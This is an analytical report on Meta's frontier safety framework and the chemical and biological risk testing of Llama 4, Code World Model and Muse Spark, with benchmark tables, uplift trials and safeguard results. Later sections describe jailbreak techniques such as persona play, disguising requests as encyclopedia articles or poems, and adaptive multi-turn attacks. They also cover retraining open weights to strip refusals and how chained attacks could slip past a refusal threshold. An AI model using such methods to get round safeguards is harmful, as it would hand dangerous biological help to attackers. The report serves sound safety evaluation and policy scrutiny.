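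Behemoth is a stronger candidate. By the same formula, it used about 5.2 × 10²⁵ operations, well below the totals for the three rivals. But Meta wrote that Behemoth outperformed GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics benchmarks. If so, it arguably matched the frontier in subjects that matter for weapons. The framework also applies during development, so Meta should have run its first tests on Behemoth while it was still in training. Neither the card nor the launch post reports any biological testing of Behemoth.

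In the card's cyber entry, Meta writes of threat modelling, "catastrophic threat scenario outcomes" and the capabilities that attackers would need, much as it does in the framework. This shared vocabulary suggests, but does not prove, that Meta used at least part of the framework's process for cyberattacks. The chemical and biological entry has no such language.

If the framework applied to Scout and Maverick, Meta must have rated them moderate; otherwise, they needed no rating. The framework does not require Meta to announce which models are covered, so an outsider who finds a release without a rating cannot tell whether Meta exempted the model, rated it privately or skipped the process.

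### The earlier study of Llama 3

Meta had disclosed much more nine months earlier. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the technical paper that accompanied Llama 3.1, describes an uplift study in which teams of two had six hours to write a fictitious plan for a biological or chemical attack. Some teams had no formal training, and others had some training and practical experience in science or operations.

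The control teams had only the internet. The others also had Llama 3 models that could search the web, read PDF files, run code and look things up in a collection of hundreds of relevant scientific papers. Meta's researchers found that the models provided no significant uplift. After checking the results with weapons experts, they concluded that releasing Llama 3 had a low risk of increasing the danger of chemical or biological attacks.

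This result was typical for its time. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of the early research, lists two other studies, of 45 and 100 participants, that compared language models with the internet. Neither found statistically significant uplift.

The study tested planning rather than laboratory work, and six hours is not long. Zhang and colleagues later found large gains on computer-based tasks, but they allowed up to 13 hours for the most involved ones. However, Meta chose a demanding comparison, the internet alone. A model that gives no significant uplift over the internet alone is unlikely to give any over the internet plus other AI models, which is the baseline in the 2025 framework.

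The result does not apply to Llama 4, because Llama 4 was a better model. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Maverick scored 69.8%, compared with 49.0% for the largest Llama 3.1 model. Meta lists graduate-level knowledge of biology and chemistry as one of the enabling capabilities for CB 1, so a gain of almost 21 points was a good reason to test again, even though GPQA is not a weapons test and many of its questions are about physics.

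Meta also already had a suitable study design, since the Llama 3 teams closely resemble the "small cells of low or moderate skill actors" in the framework's CB 1 scenarios. Meta could have repeated the study with Llama 4, and the card's vague wording does not rule this out. It probably did not, since it had described the earlier study in detail. The framework makes uplift studies optional, so leaving one out would not have broken any promise.

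### How outsiders judged the disclosure

The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 AI Safety Index compared what seven companies had disclosed about tests for dangerous capabilities. It recorded that Meta had tested for chemical and biological risks, but with "no details provided". The last column below shows how many pages of each company's model card deal with frontier risks of all kinds.

| Model | Chemical and biological testing, as the Index described it | Pages on frontier risks |
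|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | High level of detail, with scores, baselines and more than ten evaluations | 36 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | Moderate detail, with scores and baselines | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) | Moderate detail, with scores and baselines | 8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | Minimal detail, no scores | 1 |
| DeepSeek R1, Grok 3 (xAI), GLM-4 (Zhipu AI) | None | None |

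Page counts are a crude measure, and Anthropic's document covers two models. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Meta did not report how its model stood under its own safety framework, and that difference is more telling. Meta still disclosed more than the three companies at the bottom.

Meta also departed from normal practice. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, note that most frontier developers publicly document their safety tests, including those for chemical and biological misuse. They value this partly because it lets other researchers check the methods of a young science. Critics of the Llama 4 card complained that Meta had left out even what its results indicated.

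Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models reached a similar conclusion in its December 2025 *Meta Transparency Report*, which awarded a point for each kind of information that Meta had disclosed about Llama 4. Meta got no point for risk evaluations because it had described a process for assessing risk but had not published the results. Stanford's example of an adequate answer gives only a single number for each of five risks, including bioweapons design.

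Meta also got no points for naming outside organisations that tested the model before release, disclosing which contractors evaluated its risks, or showing how much its safety training helped. It did get a point for disclosing risk thresholds, based on the framework. Awarding that point was generous, since Meta had not confirmed that those thresholds governed the release of Llama 4.

### Reasons for saying little

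Meta had some good reasons to be brief. A detailed list of the weapons-related tasks a model does well could help an attacker choose a model, and test questions become less useful if they end up in another model's training data. Meta had already withheld parts of its threat scenarios from the framework for security reasons.

Meta's framework contains no commitment to publish test results or risk ratings, only a plan to "continue sharing relevant information" through documents such as model cards. The Seoul pledges do call for public transparency about how companies carry out their frameworks, except for details that would increase risk.

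Security is a good reason to withhold test questions and methods, but a much weaker reason to withhold the conclusion. Meta published its conclusion about cyberattacks in the same card. Five months later, Song and colleagues published scores from biological tests of Code World Model. By April 2026, Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) had a full section on chemical and biological risks, including the model's ability to fix problems in laboratory work. Meta now promises that such reports will cover its test results, its reasons for releasing a model and the weaknesses of its evaluations.

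Developers can also publish results from human trials without revealing anything dangerous. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which 20 novices tried to plan the reconstruction of a virus, ten using a new model called Beam and ten using an existing one, Kimi K3. Nine Beam users and eight Kimi users scored zero. The report warns that the trial was small and covered only one pathogen, but still concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. Because the report includes the numbers, readers can see that 20 people are too few to support such a firm conclusion.

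A conclusion alone from Meta would have been weak evidence, because a test can easily understate what a model can do. In CyberSecEval 2, an earlier set of Meta's cyber tests, models scored poorly and Meta inferred that they were far from being useful to attackers. Other researchers then raised the score on one test from 5% to 100% by letting the model reason step by step and use tools. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) similarly warn that flawed assessments and inadequate benchmarks may create a false sense of security about biological risk.

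Meta may have written so little because it found little of concern. Mowshowitz presumed that the main protection against catastrophic misuse was that Scout and Maverick were not capable enough to cause new trouble. This is plausible, and under the framework it would have been an acceptable reason to release them. But Meta could have said so in a sentence or two by naming a comparable open-weight model and reporting that Llama 4 did no better on biological tests, which is essentially how it later justified releasing Code World Model.

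Meta's best defence is that it published Llama 4's weights, so anyone with enough computing power could run their own biological tests on the model, even with the safeguards removed. Outsiders can test a hosted model only on the company's terms. Meta makes this argument in the framework. But most outsiders could start testing only after the release, when it was too late for a bad result to stop it.

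## How capable in biology was Llama 4 when it was later measured?

Llama 4 Maverick matched or slightly beat human specialists on three hard tests of laboratory know-how, but it solved only about one in six problems on a test of faulty protocols. These scores come from the Code World Model preparedness report, which Song and colleagues published on 24 September 2025, more than five months after Meta released Llama 4. They used Maverick as one of three comparison models and gave no scores for Scout, the smaller Llama 4 model.

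### What the tests ask

Scores are percentages of correct answers. The ± values give Maverick's 95% confidence intervals, and a dash means Song and colleagues gave no human score.

| Test | Llama 4 Maverick | Human experts | Code World Model | Qwen3-Coder | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 27.3 ±7.4 | 22.0 | 23.8 | 25.7 | 40.7 |
| Human Pathogens Capabilities Test | 39.4 ±8.6 | 31.0 | 31.2 | 33.2 | 48.1 |
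| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 41.8 ±6.7 | 33.0 | 32.7 | 38.5 | 47.4 |
| BioLP-Bench | 15.9 ±2.6 | – | 17.7 | 12.5 | 25.0 |
| WMDP-Bio | 86.4 ±1.8 | – | 78.1 | 83.2 | 86.3 |
| WMDP-Chem | 76.5 ±4.2 | – | 64.6 | 65.9 | 73.3 |
| Meta BioKnowledge Proxy, one right answer | 71.8 ±6.0 | – | 69.5 | 71.1 | 76.5 |
| Meta BioKnowledge Proxy, several right answers | 40.7 ±8.8 | – | 28.7 | 35.2 | 42.2 |
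| Meta BioProtocol Proxy | 46.0 ±4.8 | – | 43.6 | 51.0 | 50.3 |

The first three tests come from SecureBio, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do in biology. The virology test covers why experiments with viruses go wrong and how to fix them. The human pathogens test covers practical work with the disease-causing organisms that most concern biosecurity experts, and the molecular biology test covers troubleshooting common laboratory tasks.

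All three are harder than ordinary multiple choice. A question might list five statements, and a model gets credit only if it picks every true one and no false ones. Random guessing would get such a question right about once in 32 tries, so 27% is far better than chance. The format affects scores a lot. On Meta's BioKnowledge Proxy, Maverick scored 71.8% on questions with one right answer and 40.7% on a separate set with several.

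WMDP-Bio has 1,273 multiple-choice questions, and its chemistry counterpart, WMDP-Chem, has 408. In the open-ended BioLP-Bench, a model must find the error in a faulty protocol and ignore harmless changes, and another AI model grades its answer.

Meta developed the two proxy tests, BioKnowledge and BioProtocol, with the firm Frontier Design Group and outside experts. For BioKnowledge, the experts listed laboratory work relevant to obtaining, producing and processing dangerous agents, then wrote questions about similar but less harmful agents. The questions cover troubleshooting and knowledge people usually pick up by doing the work. BioProtocol tests whether a model can correct or complete a protocol. These two tests are the closest to Meta's threat scenarios, but without a human score for comparison, it is hard to tell whether 46% on BioProtocol is good or bad.

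### Did Maverick beat the experts?

Maverick scored above the experts on all three SecureBio tests, but only its interval for molecular biology, 35.1% to 48.5%, lies entirely above the expert figure. Its interval for human pathogens starts at 30.8%, just below the experts' 31.0%. Its interval for virology runs from 19.9% to 34.7%, so Maverick could have been slightly worse than the experts or much better.

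These intervals are wide mainly because the tests are short. Song and colleagues used 101 virology questions and 100 on human pathogens. They asked each question several times, which reduces the effect of random variation in a model's answers but does not add questions. Halving the intervals would take roughly four times as many questions.

The three results are stronger evidence together than separately. Across the three tests, Maverick led the experts by an average of 7.5 percentage points. If we treat the tests as independent and the expert scores as exact, the 95% interval for that average is about 3 to 12 points, which suggests a real lead. But the expert scores are not exact, even though Song and colleagues print them as "±0.0", because they come from a limited number of people who each answered a limited number of questions.

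The experts also had an advantage, because each answered only questions in their own specialty while Maverick answered all of them. A model that matches specialists across all their fields has broader knowledge than any one of them. But Maverick got nearly three-quarters of the virology questions wrong, and a beginner would have trouble telling which answers to trust.

Song and colleagues also ran parts of LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks, and the models did less well. All four scored below human experts at finding errors in published protocols and at working with genetic sequences.

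Maverick's scores may slightly understate its ability. Song and colleagues tried six system prompts (standing instructions to the model) with Code World Model on some tests, and its score on the human pathogens test varied by up to five points depending on the prompt. They do not report trying different prompts with Maverick, which they ran on its default settings. They also left out questions with images, though Maverick can read images and virologists often have to interpret them.

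Maverick refused no questions on any of the biology or chemistry tests, so refusals did not lower its scores. SecureBio has found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refuse between 35% and 90% of the questions in its human pathogens and molecular biology tests. Maverick's safety training therefore gave little protection on this material, even before anyone tried to remove it.

### A baseline without a rating

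Song and colleagues rated Code World Model moderate because it performed no better than the other three models. The model's technical paper, *CWM* (2025), repeats the comparison and the rating.

The scores support the comparison. Code World Model came last in eight of the nine rows in the table. On the other, BioLP-Bench, it beat Maverick and Qwen3-Coder but not gpt-oss-120b. The comparison was also easy, since Code World Model is a coding specialist with 32 billion parameters and Maverick is a general model with 400 billion. It would have been much harder with a new model that scored above the other three on some tests and below them on others.

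Song and colleagues gave a risk level only to Code World Model. Llama 4 became part of the baseline for judging other models even though Meta had never published a risk level for it. A score below Llama 4's therefore could not by itself show that a model's risk was acceptable.

The missing rating did not affect the result. Code World Model scored below gpt-oss-120b on all nine measures, so Meta could have reached the same conclusion without Llama 4. The missing rating would matter more for a new Meta model that was weaker than Llama 4 but stronger than every other model in the comparison.

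The comparison also implies that Meta does not consider a model "high" just because it scores at expert level. Meta published the weights of Code World Model, which Song and colleagues acknowledge scored within two percentage points of the human experts on all three SecureBio tests.

One early reviewer thought this was the best evaluation report Meta had published, but rejected its reason for leaving out malicious retraining. The report assumed that attackers would not be experts, but the reviewer argued that a single expert could retrain an open-weight model and publish the result for everyone else. OpenAI did test malicious retraining before releasing gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that it produced substantial gains on many biology tests, and warns that tests of other open models understate the worst case if they leave it out.

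### Checks from outside Meta

People outside Meta wrote most of these tests, but Meta ran them, chose the settings and published the scores. Independent biological results for Llama 4 are hard to find. SecureBio tests models from nine companies in the same way and publishes the scores on a dashboard, but its announcement of the dashboard gives no figure for Llama 4. Since anyone can download the model, others may well have tested it without publicising the results.

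Maverick quickly fell behind later models. In November 2026, the new model Beam scored 52% on the text-only virology questions, level with DeepSeek V4 Pro and nearly double Maverick's score, according to *Beam Model Technical Report*. Two other models in that comparison scored higher.

Easy tests no longer distinguish good models from very good ones. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed biology tests with item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability together. They found that many tasks are no longer informative, and that recent models have improved mostly on the difficult tasks that researchers think matter most for real risks. Maverick's best result, 86.4% on WMDP-Bio, is therefore probably its least useful.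 Maverick practically tied with gpt-oss-120b on that test but scored 13 points lower on virology.

### What do test scores show about real attacks?

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) examined how eight AI companies test for biological risk. They found that companies relied heavily on automatically graded question sets, which made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

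They consider the virology test much more informative than WMDP or LAB-Bench, because it targets practical knowledge relevant to making viruses and its questions were meant to be impossible to answer with an internet search. They thought many WMDP questions were closer to a science quiz. The LAB-Bench protocol task uses a published protocol with an error deliberately added, but a real attacker could look up the correct version.

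A low score on these tests is more informative than a high one. A model that can't answer questions about laboratory work probably can't help anyone do it, but a model that can answer them may still fail to help a beginner who describes the problem badly, drops the sample or has no laboratory. Ho and Berg concluded that the evaluations of the time were not strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but made the danger plausible enough that companies could not rule it out. They thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding protections to Claude Opus 4 on that basis.

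Sceptics point out that an attacker needs manual skills, which people learn by practice, as well as equipment and materials that are expensive and hard to buy without attracting attention. Ho and Berg accept that the companies' tests largely miss these obstacles, but they question how much the obstacles matter. Virologists do not seem to rank manual skill far above other barriers, and many people already have access to a laboratory.

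SecureBio also treats the question as unsettled. One of its aims for 2026, listed in its review of 2025, is to understand how advances in AI translate into actual risk. One of its researchers gave a more worrying account in a talk, *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*. According to the published summary, the team had checked AI-written protocols in laboratories and confirmed that they worked. This is good evidence that a model can write a sound protocol, but a beginner would still have to carry it out.

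### Novices with the same kind of help

Maverick's scores can be compared with human performance because Zhang and colleagues gave novices the same three SecureBio tests. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy worked through the written tests over two months, and 47 people with scientific backgrounds and programming experience did the coding tasks. AI made the novices far more accurate, but they often scored lower than the models did on their own, so they were not using the models' full capabilities.

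AI made much less difference in the laboratory. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, about one in twenty people in each group finished the core work. The trial was designed to realistically test people who didn't know how to do the work, so participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no protocol. They had to choose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and could try as often as they liked.

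AI helped most with growing cells. In the AI group 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those who had only the internet, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average. The researchers tracked 22 intermediate steps across four tasks, and for 21 of them, more people in the AI group reached the step.

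AI did not help participants finish assembling DNA, because the models often recommended the wrong sequences and reagents and the participants did not know enough to notice. The AI group and the internet group both named YouTube as their most helpful resource. People who used AI more were no more successful at growing cells than those who used it less. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

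The main result is weak evidence against uplift. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the actual rates were so low that the trial could easily have missed a large effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials, so they did not test the difficulty of obtaining them.

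An even smaller trial, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, had a similar result. Ten novices tried to make bacteria produce proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. Those with AI did somewhat better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Neither laboratory trial provides direct evidence about Llama 4. Hong and colleagues used no Meta models and chose their models partly for their scores on the virology test. One was OpenAI's o3, which scored 43.8% on the full version of the test, including images. Maverick would probably have helped the participants less.

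### Should Meta have rated Llama 4 "high"?

Llama 4 Maverick probably did not cross the biological risk thresholds in Meta's 2025 framework, because the framework's baseline includes other AI models. By April 2025, an attacker could already use several strong hosted models. The laboratory trial also found that models probably better than Maverick gave at most modest benefits, even compared with using the internet alone.

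This conclusion is incomplete because the table does not show how Maverick compared with the models available when Meta released it. Qwen3-Coder and gpt-oss-120b came out later. The most relevant comparison would have been with the best open-weight models of April 2025, such as DeepSeek's. If Maverick had been well ahead of them in biology, the case for "high" would have been stronger. Meta could have checked this before the release with the tests it used five months later, or at least with those that already existed.

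The answer is less clear if the control group has only the internet. A novice who copied Maverick's answers would have scored 27.3% on the virology test, more than specialists scored with internet access. That would be a large improvement for almost any beginner. Meta's first threat scenario (TS.1.1) is about small groups gaining enough scientific ability to succeed at complex work, so someone could reasonably call the uplift on written tasks significant by this comparison.

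A sceptic would say that written tasks are the wrong measure. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* argues for precise threat models and for experiments with clear controls and realistic conditions, and against relying on assessments that lack a sound theory or method. By that standard, none of the scores in the table could justify calling a model dangerous. The laboratory trials come closest to meeting the standard, and novices with AI usually still failed in them. Maverick's weak results on BioLP-Bench and the LAB-Bench protocol task also fit the sceptical view, because both test the ability to find mistakes in protocols, which a struggling novice would need help with.

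The sceptical case is stronger for CB 1, which concerns people with little skill, than for CB 2, which concerns trained and well-funded attackers. Trained attackers could recognise many of Maverick's wrong answers and use the right ones, and they would not need a model to teach them how to handle cells. The novice trials did not measure how much trained attackers would gain from a model.

Meta lists PhD-level proficiency for the CB 2 production scenario (TS.2.1). A model that matches specialists on tests of virology, human pathogens and molecular biology arguably has that proficiency. If the framework covered Llama 4, scores like these should have led Meta to test further. For example, it could have run an uplift study in which trained biologists planned and troubleshot harmless work with and without the model.

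## Did the thresholds change decisions after the 2026 rewrite?

The rewritten thresholds changed how Meta rates its models and what it does before releasing them, but there is no public case of Meta withholding a model because of them. In April 2026, Meta could not rule out that its new Muse Spark model, without safeguards, posed a high risk of helping people make chemical or biological weapons. It added safeguards, rated the remaining risk moderate or lower, and released the model in its own app. Six months later it published the weights of a model from the same family.

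### What Meta rewrote

Meta dated the new policy 7 April 2026. The main differences from the 2025 text are these:

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| High | The model gives significant uplift towards a scenario | Deploying the model could substantially contribute to a scenario |
| Action at high | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Critical | The model would uniquely enable a scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk |
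| Action at critical | Stop development | Develop with mitigations |
| "Net new" | Not possible with existing tools | Not possible with existing tools and no general-purpose AI |
| Published results | "Relevant information", for example in model cards | A preparedness report for each frontier release, open or closed |
| Who decides | A leadership team | The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk |

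A model "substantially contributes" if it is "a material factor in a given outcome". Two equally capable models can therefore both be rated high, because a group of novices would rely on whichever one they chose. The new wording also closes a gap in which a model could be neither critical nor high if it enabled a scenario, but not uniquely.

The new thresholds also require less evidence. In 2025, Meta had to conclude that a model *would* uniquely enable a scenario before rating the model critical. Now it asks whether a model *could* contribute, and it can answer yes whenever its tests fail to rule that out. This partly addresses the complaint by Collman and colleagues that companies act only on positive test results.

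Meta only partly changed its baseline. It now disregards general-purpose AI when deciding whether an outcome is "net new", so it can no longer drop an outcome from its list of dangers because a rival's model already makes it possible. But under Meta's definition of an uplift study, the control group still has access to "existing AI models". A study that followed this definition would again show no uplift for a model that was no better than competing models.

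Meta still gives no number for "substantially". It sets no numerical limit for biological ability and relies on comparisons with experts where it can make them. For hacking, however, a model stays at moderate if it solves fewer than 75% of the simple challenges in every category, given ten tries at each challenge.

Meta dropped the CB 1 scenario in which small cells learn to carry out wet-lab protocols consistently and replaced it with one in which they learn to increase the impact of attacks that would otherwise do little damage. This change has received little attention. The laboratory trials in which novices with AI mostly failed were good evidence about the old scenario but are weaker evidence about the new one. Meta kept the other CB 1 scenario, about gaining enough scientific ability for complex work.

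The new definition of a frontier model would probably have covered Llama 4. A model now qualifies if it took at least 10²⁶ operations to train. By the estimates above, neither Maverick nor Behemoth reached that threshold. But a model also qualifies if it is likely to be more capable than Meta's existing models in any of the framework's risk areas, and Maverick was well ahead of Llama 3.1 in science. Meta would then have had to publish its results and its reasons for the release. The capability test is also more durable. According to Fortune, Meta says its new methods can match Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing power, so a limit on computing power alone would miss increasingly capable models.

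### How much looser is "deploy with mitigations"?

The new labels are plainly softer. Meta's own list of changes acknowledges that all the thresholds "now permit proceeding with sufficient mitigations".

The change at the high level is smaller than it looks, because the 2025 text also let Meta release a high-risk model once it had reduced the risk to moderate. The difference is that Meta now rates a model before adding safeguards, so "high" describes what the model can do, and outsiders can still see that rating after the release. Under the 2025 text, a good enough filter could have kept a dangerous model's rating low from the start.

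The old and new rules for the critical level are harder to compare. Meta used to stop development if it could not mitigate the risk. According to the main text, it may now continue only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower, but the table of thresholds instead requires catastrophic risks to be "within acceptable levels", which Meta does not define. Read strictly, the new rule still halts work on a model that Meta cannot make safe, but a looser reading could let Meta continue with a model that the old rule would have stopped.

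The rewrite no longer describes how Meta could move a model from critical to high by finding another barrier and adding it as a scenario. It also extends the critical level to dangers that arise before any release, including theft of the weights and misuse by employees.

Under that extension, nearly every high-risk model should be rated critical if ratings ignore safeguards. Thieves who stole such a model's weights during development would get the same help from it as if Meta had published them. Meta presumably counts its security against theft when it decides which level applies, but it does not explain how.

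The framework names two officials who set the rating and decide whether to deploy, which settles much of what the 2025 procedure left unspecified. However, the Director of Alignment and Risk, who runs the assessments, reports to the Chief AI Officer, who approves the release. Meta added whistleblower protections and says its board oversees regulatory compliance, but it gave neither the board nor any outsider a veto.

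### What the BioTIER rule permits

Meta can now release a high-risk model with safeguards, so the decision depends heavily on how good those safeguards must be. Meta requires "defensible evidence" of reliable refusal and gives one worked example, based on BioTIER, a set of 501 prompts from SecureBio. The prompts cover dangerous agents, research techniques that people could misuse, and knowledge that could directly help someone cause a pandemic. To be acceptable, a model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time when testers use typical tricks to get around its safeguards.

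A model could therefore give unsafe answers to 100 of the 501 prompts when asked directly and still pass. Under attack, it could give unsafe answers to 300.

The 40% rule is also ambiguous. It could mean that 40% of the prompts must hold up against every attack in the set, so a persistent attacker could get answers to at most 60% of them. Or it could mean that each attack, taken separately, must fail on 40% of the prompts. If five attacks each worked on 60% of prompts, independently of one another, the chance that all five would fail on a given prompt would be 0.4⁵, or about 1%. Someone who tried them in turn would then get answers to about 99% of the prompts. Real attacks tend to work on the same prompts, so the true figure would be lower, but the second reading is still a much weaker requirement than the first.

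Some leading models would still have failed the rule's 80% refusal requirement. In Meta's tests, GPT-5.4 refused about 75% of the prompts and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 60%, while Claude Opus 4.6 refused 95.4%. Meta calls the figures in the rule illustrative and says it may raise them for more capable models or riskier kinds of release.

For open weights, a refusal test is nearly irrelevant unless testers also try to train the refusals away. When Meta is considering an open release, the framework requires it to assume that attackers can train the model further, and to give the model specialised training itself to estimate the model's maximum capabilities. This requirement addresses the reviewer's objection that Meta had left malicious retraining out of its tests of Code World Model.

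### The first "high" rating

Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 as the model behind its Meta AI assistant. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, has about 19 pages on chemical and biological risks, compared with two sentences in the Llama 4 card. It lists Deloitte, Faculty, Frontier Design and SecureBio as the outside firms that helped.

Meta evaluated Muse Spark with many of the tests that Song and colleagues had used for Code World Model. It repeated them for two later versions and reported the results in the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) and the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026). The Contemplating version has several copies of the model work on a problem together.

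| Percentage correct | Llama 4 Maverick | Kimi K2.5 | Muse Spark | Contemplating | Muse Spark 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 26.1 | 41.6 | 49.7 | 51.9 | 52.0 |
| Human Pathogens Capabilities Test | 44.9 | 53.8 | 55.7 | 60.9 | 61.9 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 41.2 | 45.1 | 54.4 | 52.0 | 53.2 |
| WMDP-Bio | 85.9 | 86.8 | 88.4 | 90.3 | 89.0 |

Muse Spark scored nearly twice as high as Maverick on virology and more than twice as high as the human specialists. It was also much better at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, which had been one of Maverick's weaknesses. It correctly answered 87.3% of the questions it attempted on the LAB-Bench protocol task, compared with Maverick's 64.7%.

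Meta did not base the rating on these tests alone, because the knowledge they test is also useful in legitimate research. It worked with Faculty to build 44 tasks around "bottlenecks", the steps most likely to defeat a real attacker. Experts wrote a marking scheme for each task. Meta called a model's answers "possibly enabling" if they earned at least half of the available points on average, and "likely enabling" at 70%. It ran the tasks on an isolated computer cluster and compared Muse Spark with three unnamed open-weight models. The table shows how many tasks each model completed at the "possibly enabling" level or higher.

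| | Muse Spark | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 10 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 13 |
| Biological threats | 8 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 4 of 16 | 4 of 14 |
| Carrying out an attack | 12 of 13 | 12 of 13 | 8 of 13 | 2 of 6 |

Model C has lower totals because Meta left out tasks that it refused.

These scores are rough. Meta found that experts disagreed about the tasks, the marking and the score at which an answer would help a real attacker. They disagreed so much about which mistakes should count as fatal that Meta left fatal mistakes out of the scoring. A plan with one ruinous error could therefore still earn most of the points. Model A also marked all the answers, including its own. But the models had no internet access or other tools, so Meta regards the scores as a lower limit. A separate group of specialists reviewed some of the answers and agreed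 that the model could lower barriers for attackers.

Meta concluded that it could not rule out a substantial contribution by Muse Spark to one or more scenarios, and rated the model high risk. It gave this rating without reporting the kind of uplift study that the 2025 framework relied on to distinguish high risk from moderate.

The rating covered CB 1 and CB 2. Meta thought that Muse Spark might pose similar risks for CB 3, the development of novel weapons, but postponed a full assessment until a future release made one necessary. That release might have been Muse Spark 1.1, which outside developers can connect to their own software. Meta reports that it scored 55.2% on a set of biological design tasks, compared with 39.2% for the original. But Meta kept the high rating for CB 1 and CB 2 and gave no separate rating for CB 3.

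### Were the safeguards good enough?

Meta AI, the finished product with its filters on, refused 98.0% of the BioTIER prompts. It refused between 92.6% and 99.2% under five kinds of attack, which included having the model play a persona, disguising the request as an encyclopedia article, and rewriting it as a poem. These rates are far above the minimum in Meta's example.

SecureBio had also marked the questions in its virology and human pathogens tests that it thought a model should refuse. Meta AI refused 86.7% of the marked virology questions and 94.3% of the marked human pathogens questions. Maverick had refused none of the questions that Song and colleagues gave it from those tests, but they used a multiple-choice version and Meta used an open-ended one.

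The comparison with other companies is less fair than it looks. Meta tested its own finished product, but it tested its rivals' models through their developer APIs, without any extra filters that their consumer apps might add.

More importantly, all five attacks were fixed templates, whereas a determined attacker would read the refusal and try something else. On a general test of forbidden requests, automated attackers that adapted over several turns succeeded 44.6% of the time against Muse Spark without the product's extra filters, compared with 37.6% for GPT-5.4 and 31.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. Meta plans to run adaptive attacks on biological requests. Until it does, the 98% figure mainly measures how the product responds to people who ask directly or copy a well-known trick. On an updated run of the general test, attackers succeeded only 0.5% of the time against Muse Spark 1.1.

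Meta also watches for accounts that repeatedly seek dangerous help and looks for suspicious patterns over longer periods. It withholds the details because they would help people get around these measures. That is reasonable, but outsiders have to trust that the measures work. Meta left malicious retraining out of its assessment because users of Meta AI cannot access the weights, which is a sound reason for a hosted model.

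### From hosted models to open weights

Meta found both Contemplating (June) and Muse Spark 1.1 (July) high risk without safeguards, and released both. Contemplating refused 95.4% of the BioTIER prompts, and Muse Spark 1.1 refused 97.7%. Meta also reported high cyber risk for Muse Spark 1.1 before safeguards.

Some Muse weights are now public. AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* (2026) lists two open models in the family, Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion parameters, and Muse Spark Open. Glimmer may be too small to need a preparedness report. The April framework would require one only if Glimmer counted as a frontier model. Even a small model could count as one if it were likely to match a model that Meta had already found capable of contributing to a catastrophe.

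Muse Spark Open is a much more serious test of the thresholds. Meta released the model's weights on 15 October 2026. Meta reports in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that the model had extra safety training and met the thresholds Meta's framework requires for release. It put detailed results in the model card and promised a full evaluation report soon. An image filename on the announcement page suggests that this is an open version of Muse Spark 1.2.

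The filters and account monitoring that justified releasing the original Muse Spark do not apply to a downloaded copy, and users can remove the extra safety training by retraining the model. If Muse Spark Open has roughly the biological abilities of Muse Spark or 1.1, it would also be high risk without safeguards. Meta could then justify a moderate rating only by showing that the safeguards still work after retraining. Or the open model may lack the dangerous abilities. Meta lists filtering the training data among its protections, and filtering can remove knowledge that later safety training would only hide. The announcement contains no biological scores that would show which explanation is right.

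Meta could also defend the release by pointing out that anyone could already download Model A, which matched Muse Spark on the biological bottlenecks. This old marginal-risk argument may be a good one for releasing Muse Spark, but it can no longer determine the model's rating under the 2026 definition of high risk.

Meta judged Muse Spark Open under a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", a name that does not appear in the April policy. If Meta changed the thresholds along with the name, it may not have used the April thresholds to decide on this release.

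Meta has not released the weights of all its models. In September it would not say whether it would publish those of Muse Spark 1.3 (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta wants to keep the more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary, and that Alexandr Wang cited security and performance. Wonder's possible high rating for chemical and biological risk may have contributed to the decision, but Meta also has commercial reasons not to give away its best model.

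### How far does this answer the critics?

Critics doubted that testing before release could ever trigger Meta's upper thresholds. Muse Spark shows that such testing can trigger the high threshold, at least as Meta now defines it. But Muse Spark was far more capable than Llama 4, and Meta also judged it by a new standard.

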